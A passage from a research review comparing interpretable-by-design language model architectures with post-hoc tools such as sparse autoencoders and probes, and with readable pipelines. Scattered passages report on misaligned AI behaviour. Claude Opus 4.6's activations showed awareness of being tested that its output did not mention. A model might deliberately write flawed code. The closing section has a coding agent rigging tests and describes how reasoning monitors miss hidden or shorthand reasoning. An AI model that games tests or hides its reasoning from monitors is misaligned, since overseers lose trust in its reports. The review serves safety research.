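Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer another way to reconcile the evidence. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most on each kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15–24%. Most of the neurons specific to one kind of text were in 13–23% of the experts, but those experts also held neurons for other kinds. The division into experts therefore matches the division into subjects only roughly.

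Zhou and colleagues also tracked these neurons during training. The neurons' ranking kept changing throughout pretraining, even while the ranking of whole experts looked stable, and then hardly changed during fine-tuning. A neuron's label from the middle of pretraining could become inaccurate, but one from the end would probably still be accurate after the model is fine-tuned into a product.

Ye and colleagues think single experts are the wrong thing to label. They followed tokens through many layers and recorded the top-scoring expert in each. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes visibly different paths depending on whether it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes, or declares a type in Python. In another model, the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it shared a path across nine layers. A path through several layers can therefore identify a precise meaning even though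 each choice of expert is crude.

The difficulty is the number of paths, since nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion. Text uses only a tiny fraction of these, but labeling the thousands of groups that Ye and colleagues describe would still be far harder than labeling 32 experts. Their paths also include only the top expert in each layer, although Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight.

### Designs that aim for readable experts

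If standard experts are too broad, one remedy is to use many more of them. In image models, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that experts became more specialised in single classes of image as their number grew. Park and colleagues' model, Monet, has 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing them separately would take too much memory, so Monet stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and combines any first half with any second to form an expert. Each half therefore belongs to 512 experts, so editing one expert's weights also changes others.

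Park and colleagues trained Monet models of 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters and compared them with dense models of similar size and training. The better version of the largest model averaged 51.1% on standard tests, against 52.0% for the dense model. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. These losses are small, but the comparison is only with dense models. Monet runs all its half-experts on every token, so it gives up the reduction in computation that makes mixture of experts attractive.

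To test whether the experts were distinct, the researchers removed all those assigned to one subject and measured what the model could no longer do:

| Experts removed | Change in target score (points) |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | −5.5 |
| Biology | −4.7 |
| Law | −0.8 |
| Python | −30.6 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 |

Scores on other programming languages fell by only one or two points on average. Removing the 4% of experts most associated with toxic text cut the chance of a toxic reply to a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, without lowering scores on general tests. Removing experts is therefore a useful but incomplete way to control the model. The law score hardly changed, so most of the model's knowledge of law must have been stored elsewhere. Scores on the subject tests also could not fall far, because a model of this size scores only about ten points above guessing on them.

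*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the neurons inside each expert. Its model, MoE-X, sets negative activations to zero and sends each token to the experts expected to have the fewest active neurons. To save computation, it estimates the number of active neurons from the average and spread of each expert's weights instead of running the expert.

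The researchers tested readability on small models that learned to predict chess moves, because the true position of the pieces is known. For each fact about the board, such as whether a knight is on a certain square, they found the neuron that best predicted it, then averaged the F1 scores. Wider layers with fewer active neurons scored higher, and MoE-X beat sparse autoencoders. On ordinary text, MoE-X predicted better than GPT-2, but GPT-2 is a dense model from 2019 and weak by current standards, so the comparison shows little about how much predictive performance MoE-X gives up relative to a modern mixture of experts.

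Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Mixture of Wide Experts*. They attribute the problem to how experts write their results. A layer's output is a list of numbers, and in a standard mixture every chosen expert adds to the whole list, so even two experts with unrelated jobs change the same numbers. In their design, MoWE, each of 768 experts reads the whole token but writes to only one position in the list, and the router picks 38 experts per token.

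To measure readability, the researchers also had a language model describe positions and rate the descriptions on new passages. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so the model also rated a description borrowed from another position. If r is the rating of the right description and q that of the borrowed one, then

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

All three models in the comparison had 19 layers and trained on 10 billion tokens:

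| Model | Parameters | Loss | Right description | Borrowed description | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture | 364 million | 2.220 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| MoWE | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |

The standard mixture's descriptions fit well, but they fit other positions nearly as well. Routing alone therefore did not make the layer's output readable. This is compatible with the results of Herbst and colleagues, which concern neurons inside the experts, before the layer adds the experts' outputs together.

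MoWE's loss is 0.035 lower than the dense model's, while the standard mixture's is 0.232 lower. MoWE therefore keeps only about 15% of the gain that leads developers to use experts. Some of the difference comes from the standard mixture's extra size and its 3% greater compute per token, but a developer who chose MoWE over the standard mixture for its readability would still get much lower quality.

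The readable positions also explain only part of a prediction. Given "A right angle is 90", MoWE predicts "degrees" with a probability of 71.5%. Mankash and colleagues found that a chain of four positions, all with labels about numbers or measurement, supports this prediction. Switching off all four lowered the probability only to 67.0%.

Work on such designs continues outside the large laboratories. The LessWrong post *A research bet on SAE like expert architectures* describes an attempt to build on Monet and acknowledges that readable units may be harder to build in than to extract afterwards.

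### Training the parts separately

People can also choose the division. Branch-Train-Mix, a method from 2024, copies a model, trains each copy on a different subject, and combines the copies as experts in a single model. As Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) explain in *FlexOlmo*, the merged model then needs joint training on all the data. After that, removing a medical expert, for example, no longer removes everything the model learned from the medical data.

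FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, avoids joint training:

1. Ai2 trains a model on public text and gives it to each data owner.
2. The owner adds a second expert, which starts as a copy of the public one, and trains only that expert and its entry in the router. Everything else stays frozen.
3. Ai2 puts the owners' experts and router entries into one model.

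Every new expert has learned to work beside the same frozen one, so the experts also work reasonably well together. Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, that stood in for private collections. Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored 41% higher on average than the public model alone, and about 10% higher than models merged by earlier methods. It also beat a standard mixture trained on all the data with the same compute.

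The drawback is that the model takes more compute to run. Its largest version uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters on each token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of 30 billion.

In return, an owner can withdraw an expert and be certain that its dataset no longer influences the model, because no other weights were trained on it. Monet's removal tests can't provide that certainty. An owner can also replace an expert with a newer one, and an auditor can check what data went into each. But withdrawing an expert may not remove the facts in its dataset from the model, since the public text may contain them too.

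### Letting subjects emerge

Bhagia and Min worked on FlexOlmo and then, with Wang, criticised fixed domains because people have to label the training data, the labels may be ambiguous, and a new use may not match any of them. Their alternative, EMO, relies on documents usually being about one thing. The router averages its scores over a whole document to pick a pool of experts, then routes every token in the document only to experts in that pool. The pool size varies randomly during training so that the finished model works with pools of many sizes. The researchers also calculate the balancing penalty over many documents at once, which lets a medical document use a few experts heavily as long as other documents use the rest.

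EMO has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion per token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its tokens fall into groups such as health, US politics and film reviews. If a user keeps only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, EMO loses about one percentage point on that subject, while a standard mixture-of-experts model loses more than ten.

Wang and colleagues say that the full model matches a standard one, but it scores lower on four of five sets of tests, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and slightly higher on the fifth. Even so, no one has shown a meaningful division of a language model this size with a smaller loss in performance, and developers might adopt it just to save memory.

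The researchers suggest that operators could switch off the experts for gambling or dangerous biology. Their main experiments don't establish that this would work, because they only show that the quarter of experts they kept is enough to handle a subject. The other three-quarters might also be able to handle it, at least partly.

### Knowing which part acted

A router leaves an exact record, without extra computation, of which experts worked on each token and how much weight each one got. Experts lie on the path that computes the output, so mixture of experts meets the causal part of the test for an interpretable design. But the record doesn't explain what the experts did. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, with nearly 5 million weights each. A reader can use the label "Java and Android programming" to predict when expert 50 is likely to matter, but not to understand how it turns one line of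 code into the next. By contrast, people could follow all nine connections in the circuit for closing a string in OpenAI's weight-sparse model.

A record of which experts are active is enough for some purposes. A company that wants to withdraw licensed text, or run only the medical part of a model, needs to know which part is which but doesn't need to understand how each one works inside. Wang and colleagues also propose using the record to raise an alarm, for instance when a mathematics question strongly activates experts for creative writing. This could catch a model using the wrong experts, but it would be much less likely to catch bad behavior that involves the expected ones, because a model that deliberately wrote flawed code would probably use the same programming experts as one that wrote sound code.

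## What does a readable design add to reading an ordinary model after training?

A company that wants to know what its language model is doing can train an ordinary model and study it afterwards. If the company can answer its questions well enough with post-hoc tools, it has little reason to pay for a readable design such as the ParityTransformer, which costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a comparable dense model. A subsidy for such designs would then buy something most developers could already get for less.

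### How the tools work

The best-known post-hoc tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations at one point in the model, x, and tries to rebuild it from a few learned features:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Each v is a direction from a learned dictionary, which holds many more directions than x has numbers. The autoencoder scores every direction, keeps the k highest scores (the a's) and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the sum closer to x. People or language models then name each feature from the passages that activate it most. In 2024 Templeton and others reported as many as 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

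A transcoder has almost the same structure as an autoencoder, but its task is harder. It has to predict what comes out of a block of neurons from what goes in, which means imitating the block's calculation rather than only describing the result.

An attribution graph links such features across layers for a single prompt. Each node is an active feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature raised or lowered a later one.

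Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) show why the links between features matter. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two of the active features seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature was linked to features for writing colours as computer codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the researchers asked for the code for green.

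The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group controlled the model's answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing gives 0.5. When Claude saw only the passages that activated each feature, which is the usual way of naming features, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes and its links to later features improved the score only moderately, to 0.355.

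### What they find in production models

Post-hoc tools have explained some narrow behaviour in commercial models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two possible answers each. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to a refusal feature that kept attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

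*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explains a language model's activations in sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although the model didn't mention this in its output. The tool's training doesn't directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

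Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a much worse experience with sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the training examples. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the model's activations, fitted to labelled examples:

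- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks.
- A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples.
- A detector that used about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse on the new tricks.
- A linear probe also did worse when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was throwing away relevant information.

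The team stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It still found them useful for exploring data, where they revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on such problems with simpler methods.

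This counts against autoencoders but not against post-hoc interpretability in general, because a linear probe is also post-hoc and takes very little compute. If a buyer mainly wants to detect harmful requests, the readable design has to outperform the probe.

Both companies have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now gives more weight to work that could help within 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

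Developers may no longer want complete explanations, in which case they won't pay for designs that offer them. Or complete explanations of ordinary models may have proved too hard to get, and readable designs could fill that gap. The second reading fits Lindsey's account of the old agenda somewhat better, but the urgency he describes concerns models that companies are already deploying, and a new architecture can't help with those.

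Barez, Wu and colleagues review the whole field of interpretability in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They write that it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough to catch the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Features of the model, the data or the tool?

The central objection to sparse autoencoders is that they may find patterns the model doesn't use. Text falls into categories, such as French or legal writing, so an autoencoder could sort activations into those categories even if nothing later in the network depended on them.

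Mack and colleagues cite two troubling results. In 2025 Heap and others trained autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights, and language models could describe the features nearly as well as those from trained transformers. In 2026 Korznikov, Galichin and others replaced parts of the autoencoders with noise, and these versions matched fully trained ones on descriptions, concept detection and causal edits. Barez and colleagues list another known problem, which is that autoencoders trained from different random starts find different features.

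Another problem is absorption. Suppose one feature means "European city" and another means "Paris". The autoencoder can activate one fewer feature on passages about Paris if the "Paris" feature also encodes that Paris is a European city. The "European city" feature then doesn't activate on those passages, and someone who looked only at passages that do activate it wouldn't notice that Paris was missing.

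The ParityTransformer avoids part of this objection, because the active features are its neurons' only input.

### Grading the tools against a known answer

Researchers can't normally check whether an autoencoder has found a model's real units, because nobody knows what those units are. With the Sparse Transformer, they can compare the autoencoder's results with the known direction that each of the eight active neurons in a layer adds to the output.

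Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer. They gave both tools the correct number of features and let eight be active at once, so it was possible to recover the real neurons. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature with the closest direction and measured the similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

| Tool | Error in reproducing the layer's output | Average similarity to the real neurons |
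|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

Random directions would score about 0.24, because each neuron gets the best match out of 8,192 learned features. The autoencoder's score is therefore only about halfway between that and the transcoder's. Yet the autoencoder reproduces the output with an error of less than 4%, so a tool can reproduce a layer's activations accurately without correctly identifying what produced them.

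The transcoder probably does better because it has to predict the output from the input, which rules out many convenient but false decompositions. It stayed ahead when the researchers changed the number of active features or the rule for choosing them. But 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even in a small model with exactly the structure both tools assume.

### Designed features against extracted ones

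Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer with dense models of equal loss that had sparse autoencoders added. The ParityTransformer's features were slightly better than the autoencoders' features for detecting known concepts, and they showed almost no absorption.

The ParityTransformer also did better on causal edits, a test in which researchers change a few features to flip the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". It needed fewer changes on all three tasks tested. Its lead was smallest on identifying which of two people receives something. That task depends heavily on attention, where the design has no bottleneck.

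In the steering test, a language model scored how strongly the generated text expressed a chosen concept. The ParityTransformer's best score was about 0.23, against 0.18 for the dense model, and its writing deteriorated less as the steering got stronger. The researchers suggest that its later layers may discard the unnatural part of the steering because they keep only the strongest features.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted the word pair "deploy" and "confidential" in 1,024 places in the training text, then tried to find the altered documents using the model's features. The features built in by design worked about as well as those of an autoencoder, which has to be trained separately. Neither set of features found most of the documents.

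The ParityTransformer's lower score for automated descriptions matters less than it seems, since features from random networks do well on the same kind of test. But its wins over autoencoders at detecting concepts and making causal edits also mean less if autoencoders full of noise match trained ones on those tasks. Mack and colleagues compared their design with autoencoders but not with transcoders, which did much better in the Sparse Transformer.

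Matching the models by loss also ignores the capability a developer would give up by choosing the readable design. The larger ParityTransformer trained on 20 billion tokens, while the dense model matched to it needed only 3 billion. A developer who spent the same compute on a dense model would get a more capable one and could still read it with post-hoc tools.

### Ordinary neurons may be more readable than they looked

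A newer line of work, on reading the neurons of ordinary models, could weaken the case for readable designs more directly. Neurons are already part of a model's computation, so if people could read them, they would not need to ask whether a separate tool had invented the features it reports.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can mostly read ordinary models after training. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, an image network seemed to store a car feature among neurons that detect dogs. He now thinks he misread it, because nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. In early checks of Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. He estimates that about 90% of these units have one main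 function and 2–4% remain unexplained.

His colleagues give firmer numbers for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predictions based on the descriptions also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, though only where the neuron responds strongly.

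In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons chosen without further training steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

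The sparsity result may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token. The largest had to keep only 21.5%, but needed about twenty times as many neurons in total. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is also a mixture of experts, so its router had already narrowed the choice of neurons, and Tigges and colleagues did not alter the one expert that is always active. If a model needs thousands of neurons for every token, each neuron could still be readable, but following a whole prediction would be much harder.

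In Cammarata's work on image networks, almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older network, were interpretable. After he added ordinary improvements that other researchers had made to help deep layers learn, 99–100% were, with no change in the network's size or training data. This supports the idea that architecture affects legibility. But if language models behave the same way, developers would get much of the benefit while pursuing performance, without subsidies.

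Investors and developers seem interested in this possibility. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### Finding a problem and ruling one out

People can replace post-hoc tools without replacing the model, a practical advantage that benchmark scores don't measure. Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* describe an improved lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Researchers can use it in place of the older version immediately. To use a better version of the ParityTransformer's bottleneck, a developer would have to train another language model. Autoencoders are less convenient because, as Smith and colleagues note,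 they require a lot of training up front, but probes, lenses and neurons avoid most of it.

Readable designs could still provide good evidence that something is absent from a model, which these tools can't. An auditor whose tool misses half of what is in an ordinary model still learns something if she finds an active feature for deception. She learns much less if she finds none, because the deception could be in the half she can't see. In a model where all information passed through features she understood, finding none would be good evidence that there was no deception.

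No language model yet lets a buyer rule out problems, since both the ParityTransformer and Steerling-8B leave much of their computation opaque. A buyer can use post-hoc tools to find problems today, but one who needs to rule them out would be paying for research toward a model that doesn't exist.

### Small readable models as teachers

Small readable models can be useful even if no company sells one. The Sparse Transformer has already given researchers a reason to prefer transcoders to autoencoders when they study large models. Its developers released all 35 versions, with copies saved after each tenth of training, so others can test new tools on them or watch features form. A modest research grant could pay for many such models.

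As with bridges between sparse and dense models, success here would give developers less reason to make their large models readable. But it is uncertain how far the lessons would apply to large models, because a tool that finds the features of children's stories could still miss a large model's plan to deceive its users.

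## Can a system be understandable when its components are not?

Some researchers would leave the networks opaque and make the system around them readable. They would combine narrow models with ordinary programs. The parts would exchange text or numbers that people can read, unlike the activations inside a mixture of experts. This approach needs no new architecture, so it could give buyers some of what they want from readable models without the extra compute needed to train them.

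### Four proposals

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation, design and planning, instead of one all-purpose agent. Drexler thought it unwise to assume that anyone would ever understand the networks themselves. But developers can decide what information each part receives, and monitor what passes between parts and which services a system uses. If a system that organises food production calls on a service for making neurotoxins, its operators have good reason to stop it, whatever its networks are computing.

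Drexler's firmest claim is that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its output. This holds even if no one reads the messages. For example, a model that has never had access to customers' names can't leak them.

Ought, a research organisation, distinguished between supervising an AI system's outcomes, by adjusting the system according to how good its final results are, and supervising its process, by judging whether each step is sensible. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust based on process. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. Ought wanted the same basis for trusting AI on questions such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, where nobody can wait for the outcome.

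*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls any computation that works for unknown reasons "Magic". Conjecture proposed to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is. It also wanted its systems to reason roughly the way people do, so that their abilities and failures would be familiar. The proposal is hard to assess because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details. A Conjecture product page, also titled *Cognitive Emulation*, describes systems built from components that use language models sparingly, each trained for a specific task.

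Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA arrived at a similar design mainly by thinking about cost. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, mostly repeat a few simple operations. Small models could handle these, and the agent would call a large model only when needed. If that is right, such systems could spread without a subsidy. But a small language model is still a black box, and the argument about cost would hold even if people couldn't understand the messages.

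### A literature review, step by step

Ought's own example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. A pipeline for that question might work like this:

1. A model makes the question precise, for example whether iron tablets reduce tiredness in women who have low iron but not anaemia.
2. Another model writes search queries, and an ordinary search engine returns 40 papers.
3. A screening model checks each paper against fixed criteria, such as whether the trial was randomised and whether its participants resemble the person asking. It supports each answer with a quotation.
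4. An ordinary program discards every paper that fails a criterion.
5. A final model summarises the rest. If nothing is left, the program loosens the question and starts again.

| Step | What people can read | Errors they can spot | Errors they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The reworded question | It asks about the wrong group | It ignores a side effect nobody thought of |
| Search | Queries and titles | An obvious search term is missing | A key trial uses unusual wording and never turns up |
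| Screening | Answers and quotations | A quotation doesn't support the answer | The model is stricter with some papers than others |
| Summary | The text and its sources | A claim has no source | Weak trials get too much weight |

To use invented numbers, suppose an uneven standard passes 12 papers, 8 of which find a benefit, and rejects 28. Four of the rejections are mistakes, all of them trials that found no benefit. Restoring them would lower the share of trials finding a benefit from 67% (8 of 12) to 50% (8 of 16). Each rejection has a plausible reason, such as "unclear how patients were assigned". A reviewer who checks seven rejections at random has a 71% chance of picking at least one of the four, but she would have to read the paper itself to see the mistake, and a single mistake wouldn't show her the pattern.

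Drexler's point about missing information suggests a better safeguard, which is for the program to give the screening model only the methods section of each paper, to keep it from rejecting a trial because of its results. However, Drexler's condition is that the information must be absent from the model's training as well as from its input. A general language model's training data may include reports of the trial, and the model could recognise the trial from its methods. A small language model probably retains less, but it isn't necessarily safe, because developers usually pretrain small models on broad web text too.

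The messages may also stop meaning what they appear to mean if the operator trains all the models together to produce summaries that users rate highly. Ought points out that such end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any one measure, but "messes with the meaning of the components". The screening model might learn to write "randomised: yes" for any paper that leads to a popular summary. Ought's example is MuZero, a system that plays chess and Go. One of its three networks seems to model how the game will develop. But training rewards the networks only for working well together, so this network's output needn't describe the game in any way people could interpret.

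Ought called outcome-based training an attractor, a state that systems tend to drift into. It hoped process-based systems could be one too, because they could reject changes that blurred the roles of their parts, but it acknowledged that this seemed to be the weaker attractor. That is a problem for a temporary subsidy, because a pipeline's operator could gain by training it end to end each time a new version came out.

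### What small models save

According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Adapting a small model to a narrow task takes 10,000 to 100,000 examples and a few hours on a GPU, and an agent can collect the examples by logging its own calls to a large model. An 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and code while running about 15 times faster.

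These results compare individual models on individual skills, and far stronger general models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They also don't show how errors build up across a pipeline. Suppose a task takes ten steps. A large model costs 20 units per step and gets 99.5% of steps right, while a small one costs 1 unit and gets 98% right. If nobody catches any errors and one is enough to spoil the result:

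| Design | Cost per task | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Large model for all ten steps | 200 | 95% |
| Small models for eight steps, large model for two | 48 | 84% |

The mixed design saves 152 units per task but fails on 11 more tasks in every hundred, so it is cheaper overall only if a failure costs less than about 1,400 units, or seven runs of the large model. That is probably true for sorting customer emails. A bad loan or a missed diagnosis costs far more, so the saving matters least to the buyers who most want legibility. Checks between steps would reduce the extra failures, but building and running them would add work.

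Supporters of small models seem to agree that large models should handle the hardest cases. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default but would keep large ones for complex reasoning and "safety-critical judgment". The NVIDIA researchers also concede that the cost comparison isn't settled, because a provider can keep one shared general model in use all day more easily than dozens of specialised ones.

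The leading agent teams of 2026 combine copies of general models instead of narrow ones. People can read the messages these agents send each other, but each agent knows far more than its role requires, so limiting the information it receives, as Drexler proposes, does little to constrain it.

The agents' checks on one another are also weaker. Drexler wanted independently built services to review each other's work, because reviewers with the same knowledge and goals might behave as a single agent. If a model writes a literature summary and a copy of that model reviews it, the copy may miss an error because it shares the misconception that caused it. Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his general picture of AI development still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected.

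### The bitter lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against building human-designed structure into AI. Researchers had repeatedly put their own understanding of chess, Go, speech and vision into their programs, and at first this helped. Later, general methods that could use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, far outperformed those programs. If the pattern continues, a general model that works out its own steps will eventually outperform a pipeline that people design step by step.

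Proponents of readable systems largely accept this history. Ought wrote that structured systems for vision and language had become much worse than end-to-end ones, and that nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. Conjecture expected its own approach to be slower, and compared the difference to that between Deep Blue, the chess computer that took a lot of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, which is simpler in some ways and much stronger. By contrast, Sutton's essay cites Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion as an example of computing power beating human knowledge. Both descriptions are fair, since Deep Blue relied on search far more than its rivals did and on human knowledge far more than AlphaZero does.

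The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that learning systems still depend on human design. For example, people designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks is right, but this kind of design makes a network learn more efficiently without making its steps readable. The NVIDIA researchers object that studies of scale usually keep the architecture fixed and ignore fine-tuning, which can make a small model reliable at one task. Fine-tuning does help on narrow tasks, but developers can fine-tune large models too.

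Ought's better reply is that a model can't learn from outcomes without enough of them, and nobody has thousands of completed 30-year policies to train on. In such cases, people may only be able to check whether the process is sensible. Even so, a general model trained on problems with quick feedback might carry out that process better than a set of narrow models, so Ought's argument supports checking the steps more than it supports using specialised components.

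### Proofs that a small program can check

In formal mathematics, people can rely on an opaque model's work without reading most of it. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement to be proved, and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a neural network wrote the steps, or on why they were written.

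People still have to trust the kernel and the axioms, and they have to read the statement and its definitions carefully. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who forgot this could write a statement that looks like a famous theorem but is a different, easier one. Checking for such mistakes takes much less reading than checking a long proof line by line.

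People may learn very little from a certified proof. Suppose a model writes two correct proofs of the same theorem, one a million lines long and the other a thousand. The kernel accepts both, but a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true is much more likely to find out from the shorter one.

Proof checking also fits Sutton's lesson surprisingly well. People wrote the kernel by hand, but it only checks the finished proof and doesn't restrict how a model searches for one. A stronger general model therefore improves the whole system, whereas the hand-designed steps of a fixed pipeline can limit how much a stronger model helps.

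The method works because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as success. Programmers sometimes can too, as when they prove that a program always returns a sorted list. Nobody has stated exactly what makes medical advice good or a loan fair. An ordinary program can check whether an approved loan meets the bank's limit on debt, but not whether the limit is a good one.

### Programs that people can read

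An opaque model can also write something short enough for people to read in full. A bank could ask a language model to study its records and write a ten-line scoring rule. Analysts would read the rule, test it on held-out records and correct it. The bank would then make decisions using only the rule, without the language model. This is an advantage over TICL³, the tabular design in which a foundation model helps build a new rule for every case.

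The bank could use the most powerful model available, because it would pay for the model once rather than for every applicant. On noisy data with meaningful columns, the finished rule might be about as accurate as a black box, as simple models were for credit and recidivism. For this kind of problem, progress in opaque models helps produce interpretable ones, and nobody has to build an interpretable language model first.

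Analysts would still not know why the model chose that rule. When many rules are almost equally accurate, a model could pick one that rejects more people from a particular neighbourhood, even if each line of the rule looks reasonable. The bank could ask for several rules of similar accuracy and compare whom each one rejects. It could also have an algorithm such as CORELS make the final choice, since its selection criterion is public.

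The larger limitation is that many tasks can't be done by a short program. Nobody can write a ten-line program that summarises a contract. For a harder problem, a model could write a program of 100,000 lines, and people could in principle read all of it, but they would probably test it like any other black box instead.

### Written reasoning as an interface

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token can draw on the text so far, so the written reasoning can be part of the computation that produces the answer. When it is, people can read part of how an ordinary model reached its answer, even though the network that computed every word is opaque.

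Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains both the opportunity and its fragility. On sufficiently hard tasks, models need to write their reasoning down, which gives a monitor the chance to notice an intention to misbehave. But developers could lose that chance by changing what training rewards, or by adopting architectures that reason in activations instead of words.

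*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways in which monitoring can fail. A coding agent that is supposed to fix a bug, but instead makes the program recognise the tests and return the expected answers, could illustrate each of them:

- The agent's reasoning doesn't mention the trick.
- The reasoning mentions it in a shorthand that the monitor can't understand.
- The reasoning describes it plainly, but the monitor still predicts that the agent will behave properly.

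A better monitor could fix the last problem and perhaps the shorthand, but no monitor can recover information that isn't in the text.

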